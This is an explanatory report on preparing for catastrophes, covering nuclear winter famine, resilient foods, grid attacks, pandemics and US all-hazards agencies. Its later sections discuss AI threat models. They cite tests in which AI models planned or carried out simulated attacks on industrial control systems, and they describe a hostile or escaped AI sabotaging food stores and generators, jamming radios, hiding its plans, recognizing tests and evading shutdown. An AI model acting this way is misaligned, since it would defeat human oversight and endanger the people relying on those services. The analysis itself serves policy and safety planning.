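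AI could help monitor nuclear forces by comparing thousands of satellite images of silos, bomber bases and submarine ports and marking the few that have changed. This is much safer than using AI for missile warning, because analysts would have days or weeks to catch a mistake instead of minutes. But satellite images don't show what is inside a missile's nose, so a country could add warheads to its existing missiles without being noticed. This kind of monitoring therefore suits limits on missiles better than limits on warheads.

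The same software could also make a nuclear war more likely. Russia and China move some missiles around on trucks so that an enemy can't destroy them in a surprise attack. If a system tracked those trucks every hour to count them, an enemy could also use it to target them, and Russia and China might respond by keeping the missiles ready to launch at shorter notice. It would be safer for each country to show its mobile missiles to satellites a few at a time, at agreed times and places, and then hide them again.

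## Feeding people after nuclear winter or loss of electricity

Slower launches, hotlines, talks and verification are all meant to prevent a catastrophe. If a nuclear war happened anyway, hunger might kill more people than the explosions, many of them in countries that no warhead hit. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, estimates that explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and that environmental damage and social breakdown could kill ten times as many.

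### From burning cities to famine

The heat of a nuclear explosion can start fires kilometers away, and the blast starts more by wrecking buildings. If a city contains enough flammable material, the fires can merge into a firestorm, whose rising hot air carries soot upwards. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the rain clouds, can stay there for years, according to the National Academies report *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The soot absorbs sunlight, which warms it and keeps it aloft, and less light reaches the ground.

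Cooling would begin within weeks of a nuclear war and be worst two or three years later (Jehn 2026, *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*). The severe case researchers usually study is a US-Russia war in which 4,400 warheads explode over cities and put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. By the end of the second year, the world's croplands would be 16°C colder on average and get 68% less rain and snow.

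In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that crop production would fall by 89% in this case and that 75% of people would starve. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, cites their estimates that a war between the United States and Russia would kill over 5 billion people and one between India and Pakistan over 2 billion. Both estimates assume that food trade stops and that people adapt very little.

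### The dispute over smoke

According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, studies largely agree that the world would cool if a lot of soot reached the upper atmosphere, and mostly disagree about whether it would. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly do not. Ross points out that the laboratories have an interest in the answer, because nuclear winter would make even a successful first strike disastrous for the attacker.

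Estimates of how much of a modern city would burn range so widely that nuclear winter looks impossible at the low end and guaranteed at the high end, and the researchers' interests don't tell us which estimates are right. Jehn notes that outsiders can't easily check the work from Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory, because its data and code are hard to obtain. Critics accuse the main university group of overly pessimistic assumptions.

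The National Academies committee ran no models of its own and largely avoided choosing between the two camps. It found that the greatest uncertainties were how cities would burn and how societies would respond. Past city fires may not be a reliable basis for predictions because building materials have changed, and little is known about how rubble burns compared with standing buildings. The committee asked US agencies to run different models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists do for global warming.

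The case with 150 million tonnes of soot is best read as close to the worst possible. It requires more warheads than SIPRI counts as ready for use in all countries combined, and all of them would have to hit cities. The committee's own largest scenario involves 2,000 warheads. Even someone who thinks the weapons laboratories are probably right has a reason to prepare, because a modest chance of billions of deaths is still a very large danger.

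A United Nations panel may narrow the disagreement. The General Assembly created it in December 2024, and its 21 experts must report in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office's web page, *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Their report will be the first UN study of the subject since 1988. The panel consulted governments and outside groups in New York in April 2026, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026).

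One of the panel's deputy chairs, the Nagasaki survivor Masao Tomonaga, told reporters at the first meeting that he hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race" (The Nation (Thailand)'s *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025)). His claim goes beyond the worst famine estimates above, and skeptics may cite it as a sign that the panel had chosen its conclusion in advance.

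### Making existing food go further

The world has only about six months of food in storage, according to *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025). Much of the research on this problem, including that review, comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a small nonprofit.

The quickest way to get more food is to stop using crops for animal feed and fuel. Animals eat 36% of the calories in the world's crops, and another 9% go to biofuels and other uses. Chickens need about eight calories of feed to produce one calorie of food, and cattle need more than 30. If people ate everything farmers grow today, they would have about 70% more calories. The corn that the United States used for fuel in 2022 could have fed about 600 million people.

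High prices would cause some of this switch automatically, but laws that require fuel companies to use a fixed amount of biofuel would hinder it. García Martínez and colleagues suggest changing these laws to waive the requirement when food is scarce. This would be cheap and would also help after an ordinary bad harvest.

Another ALLFED study, *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024), estimated how many people such measures could feed in the case with 150 million tonnes of soot. The table gives the share of people who could get 2,100 calories a day in the worst month if everyone else got nothing.

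| Measures | Without food trade | With food trade |
|---|---|---|
| Less waste, and feed and biofuel crops go to people within a year | 29% | 52% |
| Also rationing, with people fed before animals and fuel plants | 51% | 69% |
| Also five resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

With no measures and no trade, the figure is 15%. This starting point is very pessimistic because it assumes that countries meet only a tenth of human needs before giving animals and biofuel production their usual share. Some of the improvement from 15% to 51% therefore comes from changes people would probably make anyway. Rationing is less likely to happen by default, since governments would have to save food for the colder later years while people were already hungry in the first.

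Without trade, resilient foods would feed another 17% of people, or about 1.3 billion. They would help far more if countries traded, because those with surplus food could export it.

### Five resilient foods

Each of the five foods in the model would feed another 2% to 6% of people if there were no trade. The foods have very different requirements.

| Food | What it needs most | Start of expansion | Limit or potential |
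|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-tolerant crops moved to the tropics | Seeds, and fertilizer sent to tropical farms | Larger harvests after 10 months | With trade, about 350 calories per person per day, a sixth of needs |
| Seaweed | Rope, and a way to dry the harvest | Farm building after 1 month | The model allows at most 10% of a person's calories |
| Greenhouse crops | Plastic sheeting over 190 million hectares | Building after 2 months | At most 13% of each country's cropland |
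| Sugar from wood | Converted paper mills | Conversion after 2 months | About half of US calories, if every suitable plant converts |
| Protein from gas-fed bacteria | New factories, natural gas and electricity | Building after 2 months | All US calories in principle |

Moving crops needs the least new technology. Farmers in the tropics would plant potatoes, sugar beets, wheat and rapeseed in places that are now too warm for them. In the coldest year, this would raise the world's outdoor harvest from 11% to 17% of normal. According to ALLFED's 2025 review of its work, a later study by the group found that moving crops could roughly double production in the worst years. However, farmers would be growing unfamiliar crops, and nobody has measured how well plants grow in the dim light of a nuclear winter.

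Seaweed tolerates cold and little light, but the model requires adding 2,100 square kilometers of farms a day. That would take about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope daily, roughly 300 times the 2016 production rate. Rivers and colleagues argue that seaweed farming can expand quickly because it grew in the South China Sea from almost nothing in 2000 to 1,500 hectares in 2011. But the model requires 140 times that area every day, so this precedent is weak. Eating too much seaweed would also give people too much iodine.

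The greenhouses would be simple frames covered with plastic, which keep plants warmer but block some of the remaining light. They would cover an area nearly the size of Mexico. Greenhouse crops also cost more than most other food, so the people who needed them most might not be able to afford them.

Factories can make sugar from wood by breaking down its fibers, much as they already process wood for paper. Converting a paper mill is faster than building a new plant, so sugar would be available earlier than bacterial protein. But sugar could safely provide only about a third of the calories in a diet that otherwise consisted of gas-fed bacteria.

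Some bacteria eat methane, the main component of natural gas. Companies already grow them in steel tanks, dry them into a high-protein powder, and sell it as animal feed. The powder is more nutritious than sugar, but slower and more expensive to produce.

### Could the United States eat without farms?

Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, tested these factory foods against a harsher disaster, in which every crop in the United States dies at once and nothing will grow again. There is no fishing or trade, but people, power stations and factories are unharmed. Richards did not think this was likely, but used it to see whether industry alone could feed a country.

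If Americans wasted less food, ate 2,100 calories a day and fed no crops to animals, their stored food would last nearly 70 months after a disaster in December. It would last only about 22 months after a disaster in September, just before the corn and soybean harvests.

In that time, the country would have to replace its farms. Growing crops under lamps would take about seven times the electricity the United States produces. Growing bacteria on natural gas is much more realistic. It would take about 16% of the country's natural gas and 6% of its electricity, along with more than 700 large factories costing about $530 billion in total.

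The plants would be hard to build in time. Richards and a company that helps finance biological manufacturing drew up a construction schedule for one plant. Under normal conditions, the first would take about 50 months to build and later ones 42. Waiving permits and rushing other steps might cut these times to 29 and 22 months.

If the disaster struck in September, food would therefore run out about seven months before the first factories opened. Fishing and wood sugar, if possible, could stretch supplies to about 26 months, but that would still not be enough. Building one working factory before the disaster would cost about $750 million, and the experience gained could save more than six months, which might determine whether the plan succeeds.

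Even the 22-month schedule leaves almost no room for delay, and Richards expects some of its assumptions to be unrealistic when hundreds of sites compete for the same equipment and engineers. The bacteria would not provide complete nutrition, so people would also need supplements. Most other large countries have less stored food per person and would run out sooner.

The study is too pessimistic about farming. Nuclear winter would leave some crops alive, so the United States would not need all 700 factories. But the study is also too optimistic about industry, because a war that caused nuclear winter would probably have destroyed American cities, along with some of the factories and pipelines that the plan depends on.

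### When electricity and industry fail

Farming can also collapse without a loss of sunlight. A solar storm, a coordinated cyberattack, or the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion could disable power grids. An extreme pandemic might keep too many people away from essential work. AI could make cyberattacks and engineered pandemics more likely.

If electricity failed, farmers would still have their land and normal weather but would run out of fuel, fertilizer and pesticides, probably after about a year. García Martínez and colleagues cite estimates that harvests would then fall by 35% for rice, 37% for wheat, 41% for soybeans and 48% for corn. These losses seem much milder than those in a nuclear winter, but they cover only what grows in the fields, and much of that food would never reach a city without trucks, mills and refrigeration.

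The following table shows how the same measures would probably perform in both disasters, judging by what each one needs.

| Measure | Nuclear winter with industry working | Industry lost, normal sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Giving feed and biofuel crops to people | Works | Works near farms, if people can move and grind the grain |
| Moving cold-tolerant crops | Works | Little use, because the climate has not changed |
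| Seaweed | Works if factories can make enough rope | Small farms near the coast only |
| Simple greenhouses | Work | Little use, and no new plastic |
| Sugar from wood, protein from gas | Work | Fail |
| Plowing with animals, and farming more land | Little use where it is too cold to grow crops | Works slowly |

The two disasters can require opposite decisions. In a nuclear winter, slaughtering most cattle early would save grain and provide meat to store. If a loss of electricity left tractors without fuel, farmers might need the same cattle to pull plows, and breeding replacements would take years. A government would have to know which disaster it was facing before it ordered a slaughter.

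A large nuclear war could cause nuclear winter and loss of electricity together. One ALLFED study estimates that a war between the United States and Russia would destroy about 3% of the world's industry, but that the loss of suppliers could cut global industrial output by 25%. Another estimates that severe cold could freeze up to nine million kilometers of city water pipes and cut off water to more than two billion people. Piling soil over the pipes would protect many of them, but factories could make only a fraction of the heating cable needed for the rest. Rivers and colleagues left all such damage out of their model, so the percentages in their table are upper limits.

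Larger food stores could make both nuclear winter and a loss of electricity less deadly, as could simple machines that replace a little of the lost power. In 2025, ALLFED researchers showed that people can convert a household oven into a wood-burning stove, and studied how to generate electricity with car engines that run on gas from wood.

### Preparations by 2026

Most of the evidence for resilient foods still comes from models. In February 2026, Jehn reported that Pennsylvania State University and ALLFED were growing plants in chambers that imitate nuclear winter conditions. The trials were unfinished at the time and would provide only a first data point, and field trials would be the next step. García Martínez and colleagues found that governments had done little or nothing to prepare for a sudden collapse in food production.

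For the 68% and 109% figures in the table, Rivers and colleagues assume that somebody first spends $30 million to $300 million on research and pilot plants. That is a small sum for a government, but far more than the field was raising. ALLFED halved its budget in 2025 after its main funder cut its support. At the end of that year, it ran its largest matching appeal ever, which covered up to $20,000 in donations. The group did use money from Longview to start a project to persuade American policymakers.

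### Why enough food may not feed everyone

Jehn argues that humanity could produce enough food in a nuclear winter with today's technology. Getting governments to share that food is the harder problem.

Export bans are the most obvious danger. Some countries stopped exporting rice in 2007 and 2008, and some restricted food exports in 2020 and 2022, although the shortages were tiny compared with those a nuclear winter would cause. If a few large exporters imposed bans, others would probably follow to protect their own people.

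Food trade would fall even without export bans. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) modeled a war between India and Pakistan that produced 37 million tonnes of soot. Most countries lost between half and all of their wheat imports, because the cold hit the main exporters hardest. When a loss of industry reduced wheat harvests by a similar amount, most countries lost only a quarter to half of their imports, because the damage was spread more evenly. The model assumes that a country with 30% less wheat exports 30% less, which is optimistic because a government would probably feed its own people before exporting any food.

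Some countries would still have food to sell. In the most severe case, Argentina could feed almost four times its population if it stopped using crops for animal feed and fuel. But that surplus wouldn't help Nigerian families who couldn't afford it, or reach ports that the war had closed. Nigeria's food stocks are small, and without trade it could run short within six months, before most resilient foods were ready. Emergency grain reserves would probably save more lives there than plans for food factories.

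The effect of hoarding is less clear. Families who bought extra food would raise food prices in the first year, when poor people could least afford the increase, but might still have some left in the coldest years. Fighting would be worse, because it could destroy harvests and factories and drive farmers from their land. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could overwhelm governments when people most needed them.

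Jehn found almost no research on how to keep trade going after a nuclear war. Countries could make agreements in advance that give each side a reason to keep trading. For example, countries that produce fertilizer and fuel could promise to supply grain exporters for as long as the grain keeps coming. A frightened government could still stop exporting grain, but it would risk losing the fertilizer and fuel it needs for its next harvest.

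## Whether food and infrastructure resilience helps in an AI catastrophe

Most AI catastrophes would not block sunlight, so a country that prepared only for nuclear winter might not be ready for one. A city that loses power runs out of water long before it needs the next harvest. In a pandemic, there might be plenty of grain in storage but nobody to drive the trucks that deliver it.

AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* explains that "resilience" in discussions of AI can mean anything that limits harm after a model's safeguards have failed, including spam filters and insurance. A much smaller group of these measures also helps prepare for nuclear war: food production, backup power, running essential services by hand, communications that work without the internet, and stockpiles.

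### An attack on power grids

A successful attack on a power grid would stop water pumps, phones, fuel pumps and card payments within hours or days. In 2018 a US advisory council studied a hypothetical outage worse than any in modern experience. It noted that a hospital that got its power back early might still be unable to function if its water and sewage systems were down (Skinner 2026, *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*). The council also found that the links between these services, and how long each could run without electricity, were poorly understood.

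AI models are getting better at planning such attacks. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets, and three produced working attack plans in about 90% of attempts (Sabin's *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, 2026). Carrying out a plan is harder, but in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model completed a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts (Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). Real hackers are using AI too. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warns of AI-written scripts aimed at industrial equipment in the energy, water and food sectors.

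Attacks on infrastructure have done limited damage so far. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) describes an attack that shut down a British power plant for four days without affecting the wider electricity supply. In some American towns, hackers altered the water pressure and officials advised residents to boil their water.

The most useful preparation is to be able to run essential services without outside networks. In *CI Fortify* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to be able to isolate their vital control systems for three months, with staff handling by hand whatever those systems normally exchange with other computers. In 2021, after attackers breached its office computers, Colonial Pipeline shut down 8,850 kilometers of pipeline as a precaution, and the US East Coast was short of fuel for a week. The company might have avoided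 the shutdown if it had been able to run the pipeline safely without its office network.

Hackers may already be inside a system when its operator disconnects it, so the Directorate also recommends spare equipment and offline backups. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has given similar advice, including that operators practice running systems manually, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Operators don't have to follow this advice. When the Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic cybersecurity at water utilities, states and industry groups challenged the policy in court and the agency withdrew it.

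Relocated crops and food factories would do little in a blackout. Food already in homes and warehouses would help more, because engineers could probably restore power within days or weeks.

An attack that destroyed large transformers would be much worse, since replacing them can take months or years, according to Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*. They estimate that farms could feed everyone even at pre-industrial yields, but much of the food would be far from the people who needed it. Their suggestions include animal-drawn carts, sailing ships, and a shortwave radio network to coordinate relief and tell people there is a plan.

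### A pandemic that empties workplaces

In an engineered pandemic, people would stop coming to work before any equipment failed. Denkenberger and colleagues describe how this could lead to a blackout. Over several weeks, a short-staffed utility falls behind on repairing storm damage. Electricity supply and demand get out of balance, power stations shut down automatically, and there are too few workers to restart them. Phones and fuel production then fail, which makes it harder to get repair parts.

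No recent pandemic has tested this. *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics* (Wormuth, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that SARS and swine flu had little effect on electricity supplies. In the first months of Covid-19, health-related absences among full-time American workers rose only slightly overall, according to *Increases in Health-Related Workplace Absenteeism Among Workers in Essential Critical Infrastructure Occupations*. A deadlier disease could also keep healthy people at home. *The analysis of factors affecting municipal employees' willingness to report to work* cites surveys in which 20–30% of working people said they would not leave home during an influenza pandemic.

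Some preparations for a cyberattack would make a pandemic harder to handle. Running a power station by hand takes more people, and a utility would have fewer available during a pandemic. Remote control would let a few healthy engineers run many sites, but it depends on connections that a utility would cut during a cyberattack. Someone with a capable AI model might try to cause both disasters at once, so utilities need enough trained substitutes to run essential equipment by hand even when many regular staff are missing.

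Utilities can also store protective equipment and house crews on site. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, they tried to keep field crews away from the public and other employees. Denkenberger and colleagues propose telling people to store water as soon as small blackouts begin. They also suggest moving people from cities to the countryside if fuel runs short, but this could spread the disease in a pandemic.

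A few weeks of food at home would let families avoid shops while an infection was spreading. New food factories would be much less useful, because they would compete for scarce workers.

### A crop disease

If someone used AI to design a disease that kills crops, the harvest would fail first, and electricity, factories and ports would still work. Nuclear winter foods are therefore better suited to this AI catastrophe than to any other. Richards studied a similar case, in which the United States loses all its crops but keeps its industry.

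A plant disease would probably attack only one crop or a few related ones. If it killed the world's wheat, governments could replace most of the lost calories by giving people some of the grain that now goes to animals and fuel. A disease that killed wheat, rice and corn, which are all grasses, would be far more dangerous. Sugar from wood and protein from gas-fed bacteria might then be essential, but production would take many months to scale up, and the number of people who survived until then would depend on food stocks.

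Other nuclear winter measures would help less against the disease. Moving wheat to the tropics would be pointless if the disease could spread there too, and simple plastic greenhouses would not reliably keep spores out. Seeds of unrelated crops and resistant varieties would be more useful to farmers, but a plan for nuclear winter might not include them.

### A nuclear war that starts with an AI error

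If an AI system's mistake started a nuclear war, burning cities would produce the same soot as in a war started by human error. The cities under attack would lose electricity and communications first, and harvests would fail later as soot darkened the sky. Preparations for nuclear winter would therefore be just as useful as in any other nuclear war.

If officials discovered that an AI error had caused the war, they might no longer trust similar software to manage ports and grain shipments. Staff who could plan deliveries without AI, and printed lists of food stocks, would then be valuable.

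### Gradual loss of human influence

Humans could lose their influence over the future without anyone going hungry. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that permanent disempowerment need not begin with an acute disaster. People might hand over one decision after another to AI until they had no realistic way to take them back.

People might lose the practical knowledge to run infrastructure themselves before governments lose the legal power to restrict AI use. Suppose a railway lets AI schedule all its grain trains, and the last human schedulers retire 15 years later. The government could still ban the software, but enforcing the ban would leave cities short of food. Grain stocks would give the railway a few months to retrain people. Regular practice, such as running the trains without AI for one weekend a year, would be better because managers would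 find out early that staff were losing the ability to schedule trains themselves.

Maintaining human skills would keep open the option of doing without AI. But a company that pays for skills it rarely uses has higher costs than its competitors, and a society that could manage without AI might still choose to keep using it. The food measures for nuclear winter would do almost nothing about either problem.

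### The extinction objection

The worst case is a hostile AI that can defeat deliberate human efforts to stop it. It could find food stores, jam radios and sabotage generators, and any preparation that hindered it enough would become a target. Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks AI could be more likely than not to cause human extinction. He argues that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct" and that the priority should be an international ban on developing more powerful systems.

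Many disasters eventually end. Soot falls out of the sky, a virus runs out of people it can easily infect, and engineers replace broken transformers. This takes months or years, and food and water can keep survivors alive until then. Krueger is right, though, that stored food has no value if everyone dies.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing every human would be difficult even for AI. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI would not have to hurry, since it could have billions of years to finish once humans had lost control. Vermeer's argument is a good reason to doubt that a single attack, such as an engineered virus, would kill everyone. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that everyone would die if an adversary could see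 who survived and keep attacking.

The objection therefore reduces the value of resilience without eliminating it. Someone who thinks nine in ten AI catastrophes would end in extinction should expect food stores to save survivors in at most one in ten. Those survivors could still number many, but saving them would be a poor reason to neglect prevention.

### Living through an emergency shutdown

Resilience could also help before a hostile AI has won. A government might be able to stop an escaped AI by shutting down networks or power, and Denkenberger and colleagues noted in 2021 that people might deliberately cut off electricity worldwide to do this. Such a shutdown could itself be catastrophic. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know that people can survive it. If so, better food supplies and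 more robust power systems would indirectly reduce the risk from AI.

A simple rule makes the argument clearer. If a shutdown would certainly work, it saves lives on average when

chance that the AI causes a catastrophe × deaths in that catastrophe > deaths from the shutdown

Suppose the AI would kill 100 million people if it succeeded, and shutting down power and networks for a month to stop it would kill 5 million in an unprepared country. The shutdown would be worth it only if the chance of catastrophe were above 5%. If preparations reduced the deaths from the shutdown to 500,000, the threshold would fall to 0.5%. These numbers are invented, but a lower threshold could matter a great deal in the first hours of an incident, when officials have only weak evidence and the AI is still spreading.

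A lower threshold also means more false alarms. If leaders acted whenever the chance reached 0.5%, as many as 199 in 200 shutdowns could be unnecessary, and each would still kill 500,000 people. Resilience makes early action less harmful, but leaders would still need good evidence that an AI was dangerous.

Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe. He also mentions medicines, and natural gas in cold countries in winter. For a shutdown lasting weeks, the most valuable preparations would be stored food and medicine, clean water, and practice in running services by hand, while seaweed farms would take too long to help.

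Officials would also need a way to reach the public without the internet. An online announcement the day before might warn the AI, so people would have to know beforehand what to do when the power went off. Backup generators can keep a hospital running, but they might also keep the AI's computers running.

This argument is plausible but has little direct evidence behind it. Leaders might hesitate for other reasons, such as the cost to the economy or the fear that a rival country would take advantage. The argument also applies only when someone has to authorize the shutdown. Gruetzemacher notes that an automatic safeguard triggers at a preset threshold, however worried anyone is about the consequences.

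Crisis exercises could test the argument cheaply. Organizers could give every team the same evidence about an escaped AI and tell a random half of the teams that their country could feed and supply its people for three months. If those teams did not order shutdowns earlier or more often than the others, the indirect benefit would probably be small.

### Whether resilience deters a hostile AI

Gruetzemacher goes further and claims that resilience could deter an AI from trying to take control at all. An AI weighing its chances would know that humans could survive shutting down the systems it needed, and it would find the outcome harder to predict.

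Deterrence would work only on an AI that plans ahead, knows about the preparations, believes that leaders would use them, and prefers the status quo to a risky attempt. An AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might take the risk anyway. Another might wait until it was stronger, or secretly sabotage the preparations first. Waiting would give people more time to find the problem, but that would help much less than the AI giving up the attempt.

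Gruetzemacher offers no experiments to support the claim. A useful test would put AI agents with goals that conflict with their operators' in simulated societies, and vary only whether people in those societies could survive a long shutdown. Researchers would have to measure whether the agents gave up, delayed or became more secretive, and check that the agents had not recognized the test. Even a clear result might not apply to more capable systems. Until someone runs such tests, deterrence should carry almost no weight in deciding how much to spend on resilience.

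### Which measures help in which scenario

The ratings in this table are judgments based on the assumption that each measure is ready before the disaster. "Food" means producing more food or diverting crops from animals and fuel, and "stockpiles" include food, water, medicine and spare parts.

| Scenario | Food | Backup power | Manual operation | Offline communications | Stockpiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
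| Attack on power grids | Partial: matters mainly in a long outage | Strong: runs pumps and hospitals | Strong: works without networks | Strong: phones fail early | Strong: cover weeks and speed repairs |
| Pandemic that empties workplaces | Partial: production needs scarce workers | Partial: still needs staff and fuel | Partial: only with trained substitutes | Partial: useful if phones fail | Strong: let people stay home |
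| Crop disease | Strong: industry still works | None: the grid still works | None: services still run | None: networks still work | Strong: buy time for new foods |
| Nuclear war through AI error | Strong: same famine as other nuclear wars | Partial: helps outside destroyed areas | Partial: replaces distrusted or broken software | Strong: coordinate relief and trade | Partial: run out before the cold ends |
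| Gradual loss of human influence | None: no food shortage | None: no power shortage | Partial: preserves skills | Partial: let people organize without AI | Partial: buy time to retrain |
| Emergency shutdown to stop an AI | Partial: too slow for a short shutdown | Partial: might also power the AI | Strong: keeps essential services going | Strong: reach people without the internet | Strong: available at once |
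| Hostile AI that defeats human efforts | None: it can destroy farms | None: it can sabotage generators | None: it can stop the operators | None: it can jam or fake messages | None: only delay the outcome |

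## Government institutions that prepare for all catastrophes

Someone, usually a government, has to pay for grain reserves, spare transformers and emergency radio networks and maintain them during the decades between disasters. An all-hazards institution is a public body that prepares for many kinds of disaster through common plans and capacities, so it could in principle prepare a country for both nuclear war and AI catastrophes.

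### Planning for what stops working

All-hazards planners start from what a country might lose, such as food, power, communications and command, rather than from the possible causes. A hospital that loses power needs generator fuel whether the cause was an ice storm, a cyberattack or a high-altitude nuclear explosion, so working out how to deliver that fuel without phones prepares for all three.

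In the United States, the approach grew partly out of civil defense. In the 1970s, states dealt with one federal office about nuclear attack and another about floods, although the same local fire and police departments would have to respond to both. President Carter merged several of these offices into the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 1979. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress required a national preparedness system that includes "target capabilities" (U.S. Code, 2022), which are things responders should be able to do in any emergency, such as sheltering large numbers of people.

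Planning by function may suit rare disasters especially well. Nobody has enough experience of nuclear winter or an escaped AI to be confident in a detailed plan for either, but officials regularly move food and restore power after storms. Such planning can also help in a disaster that nobody predicted. By contrast, DHS's *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2011), an earlier American attempt to compare dangers, covered only known threats and hazards.

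### The US act of 2022

In December 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defense bill. The act's text in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* lists nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change as examples of global threats. It also includes accidental and intentional threats from "emerging technologies", though it does not name AI.

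The act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress within a year, and every ten years after that, on the risk of global catastrophe and human extinction. The report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately. Ten years is a very long interval for AI, since a report written in 2023 and not updated until 2033 would miss most of the important developments in the technology.

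The secretary must also give each of the government's main emergency plans a strategy for keeping civilians alive. In keeping with the all-hazards idea, the act requires planners to assume that several kinds of infrastructure are down, that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the military is too busy fighting to help much. These assumptions would fit a nuclear war or a severe AI-aided attack on power grids, and they rule out the usual plan of waiting for outside help.

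FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of its completion. But the act sets no deadline for completing the strategy, so the government could put off the exercise indefinitely. The act also provides no money and gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports, according to the U.S. Code.

The original bill was stronger than the final act. A senior representative of the president would have co-chaired a committee of agencies, according to the text published by the U.S. Congress. The committee would also have judged whether plans to keep the government running were adequate for each risk, according to *Senate Report 117-254*. The final act leaves coordination to Homeland Security, which has little power over the Pentagon or the Energy Department, where much of the government's nuclear expertise is.

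### How RAND treated nuclear war and AI

The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA asked a research center that RAND runs for the department to carry out the assessment. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), was published after the act's first deadline of December 2023.

The assessment concludes that global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade. It warns that nuclear war could kill billions of people and reports estimates of its likelihood this century ranging from negligible to over 80%. It describes the likelihood of an AI catastrophe as deeply uncertain and finds little evidence of any kind, including from rigorous models. It still names ways AI could do severe harm, such as making nuclear war more likely, destabilizing critical infrastructure or leaving humans without power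 over their future.

Congress had asked for probabilities, but Willis and colleagues did not make them the main result because the evidence for many of the risks was too limited. That was reasonable, although it makes the assessment less useful for deciding how to divide a budget. Their categories of harm go beyond deaths to include social instability and the loss of human capabilities, so a disaster in which people survived but lost control of their lives could still count.

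The assessment's list of possible responses is less convincing. For nuclear war, it recommends stockpiling food and medical supplies and planning how to keep the government running. For AI, it marks response and recovery as "not applicable" because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain.

But uncertainty about what will cause a catastrophe is the main reason to plan by function. Stored food and backup communications would help in some of the AI disasters that Willis and colleagues themselves describe.

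The assessment recommends developing plans where the evidence is adequate, doing research where it isn't, and adapting plans to uncertainty that research can't remove. For AI, it would be better to write the common parts of the plan now and add the AI-specific parts as researchers learn more. Otherwise, a government could easily use the lack of evidence about AI as a reason to delay.

### FEMA in 2025 and 2026

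FEMA, the agency responsible for much of this work, began to shrink soon after RAND finished. In January 2025, President Trump created a council to review FEMA and dismissed the advisory council that Congress had established, according to the Congressional Research Service. David Richardson, who led FEMA for part of that year, worked to eliminate it but later said that the administration had given up on that goal (Hersher, 2026, *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA*).

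GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) reports that more than 4,300 people left FEMA in fiscal year 2025, 55% more than the year before. The agency had 20,968 staff in April 2026, down from 25,134 in fiscal year 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Government Watchdog Dings FEMA for Staff Reductions and Lack of Planning*. It had 240 employees available for surge support for the 2026 hurricane season, down from 600 a year earlier, according to ASIS International. GAO found that FEMA cut staff without analyzing what staff it needed, and that it withdrew its strategic plan in 2025 without replacing it.

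The FEMA Review Council's final report, approved in May 2026, does not recommend dismantling FEMA, but its changes could reduce the number of disasters that receive federal help (PBS's *Trump-appointed FEMA review board reveals recommendations for changing the agency* (2026)). The council discussed raising a damage threshold for federal aid, now $1.97 per resident, or about $20 million in a state of ten million people. Supporters said this would direct federal help towards "truly catastrophic events" (National League of Cities' *FEMA Review Council Final Report Signals Major Shift in Federal Disaster Policy* (2026)). The report also recommends standards for catastrophe planning and exercises (NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026)).

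Some of the pressure on FEMA then eased. The Senate confirmed an administrator in August 2026, and in September a federal judge ruled that a plan to halve the workforce was unlawful (Williams, 2026, *Judge rules Trump administration plan to cut FEMA workforce in half was unlawful*). But in October FEMA's chief told states to prepare to handle most disasters without federal help, according to *FEMA Tells States to Handle Disasters On Their Own* (Political Wire, 2026). A leaked memo proposed winding down routine disaster aid within six months. Richardson (2026), in *Last Chance*, supported the aim but doubted it would happen.

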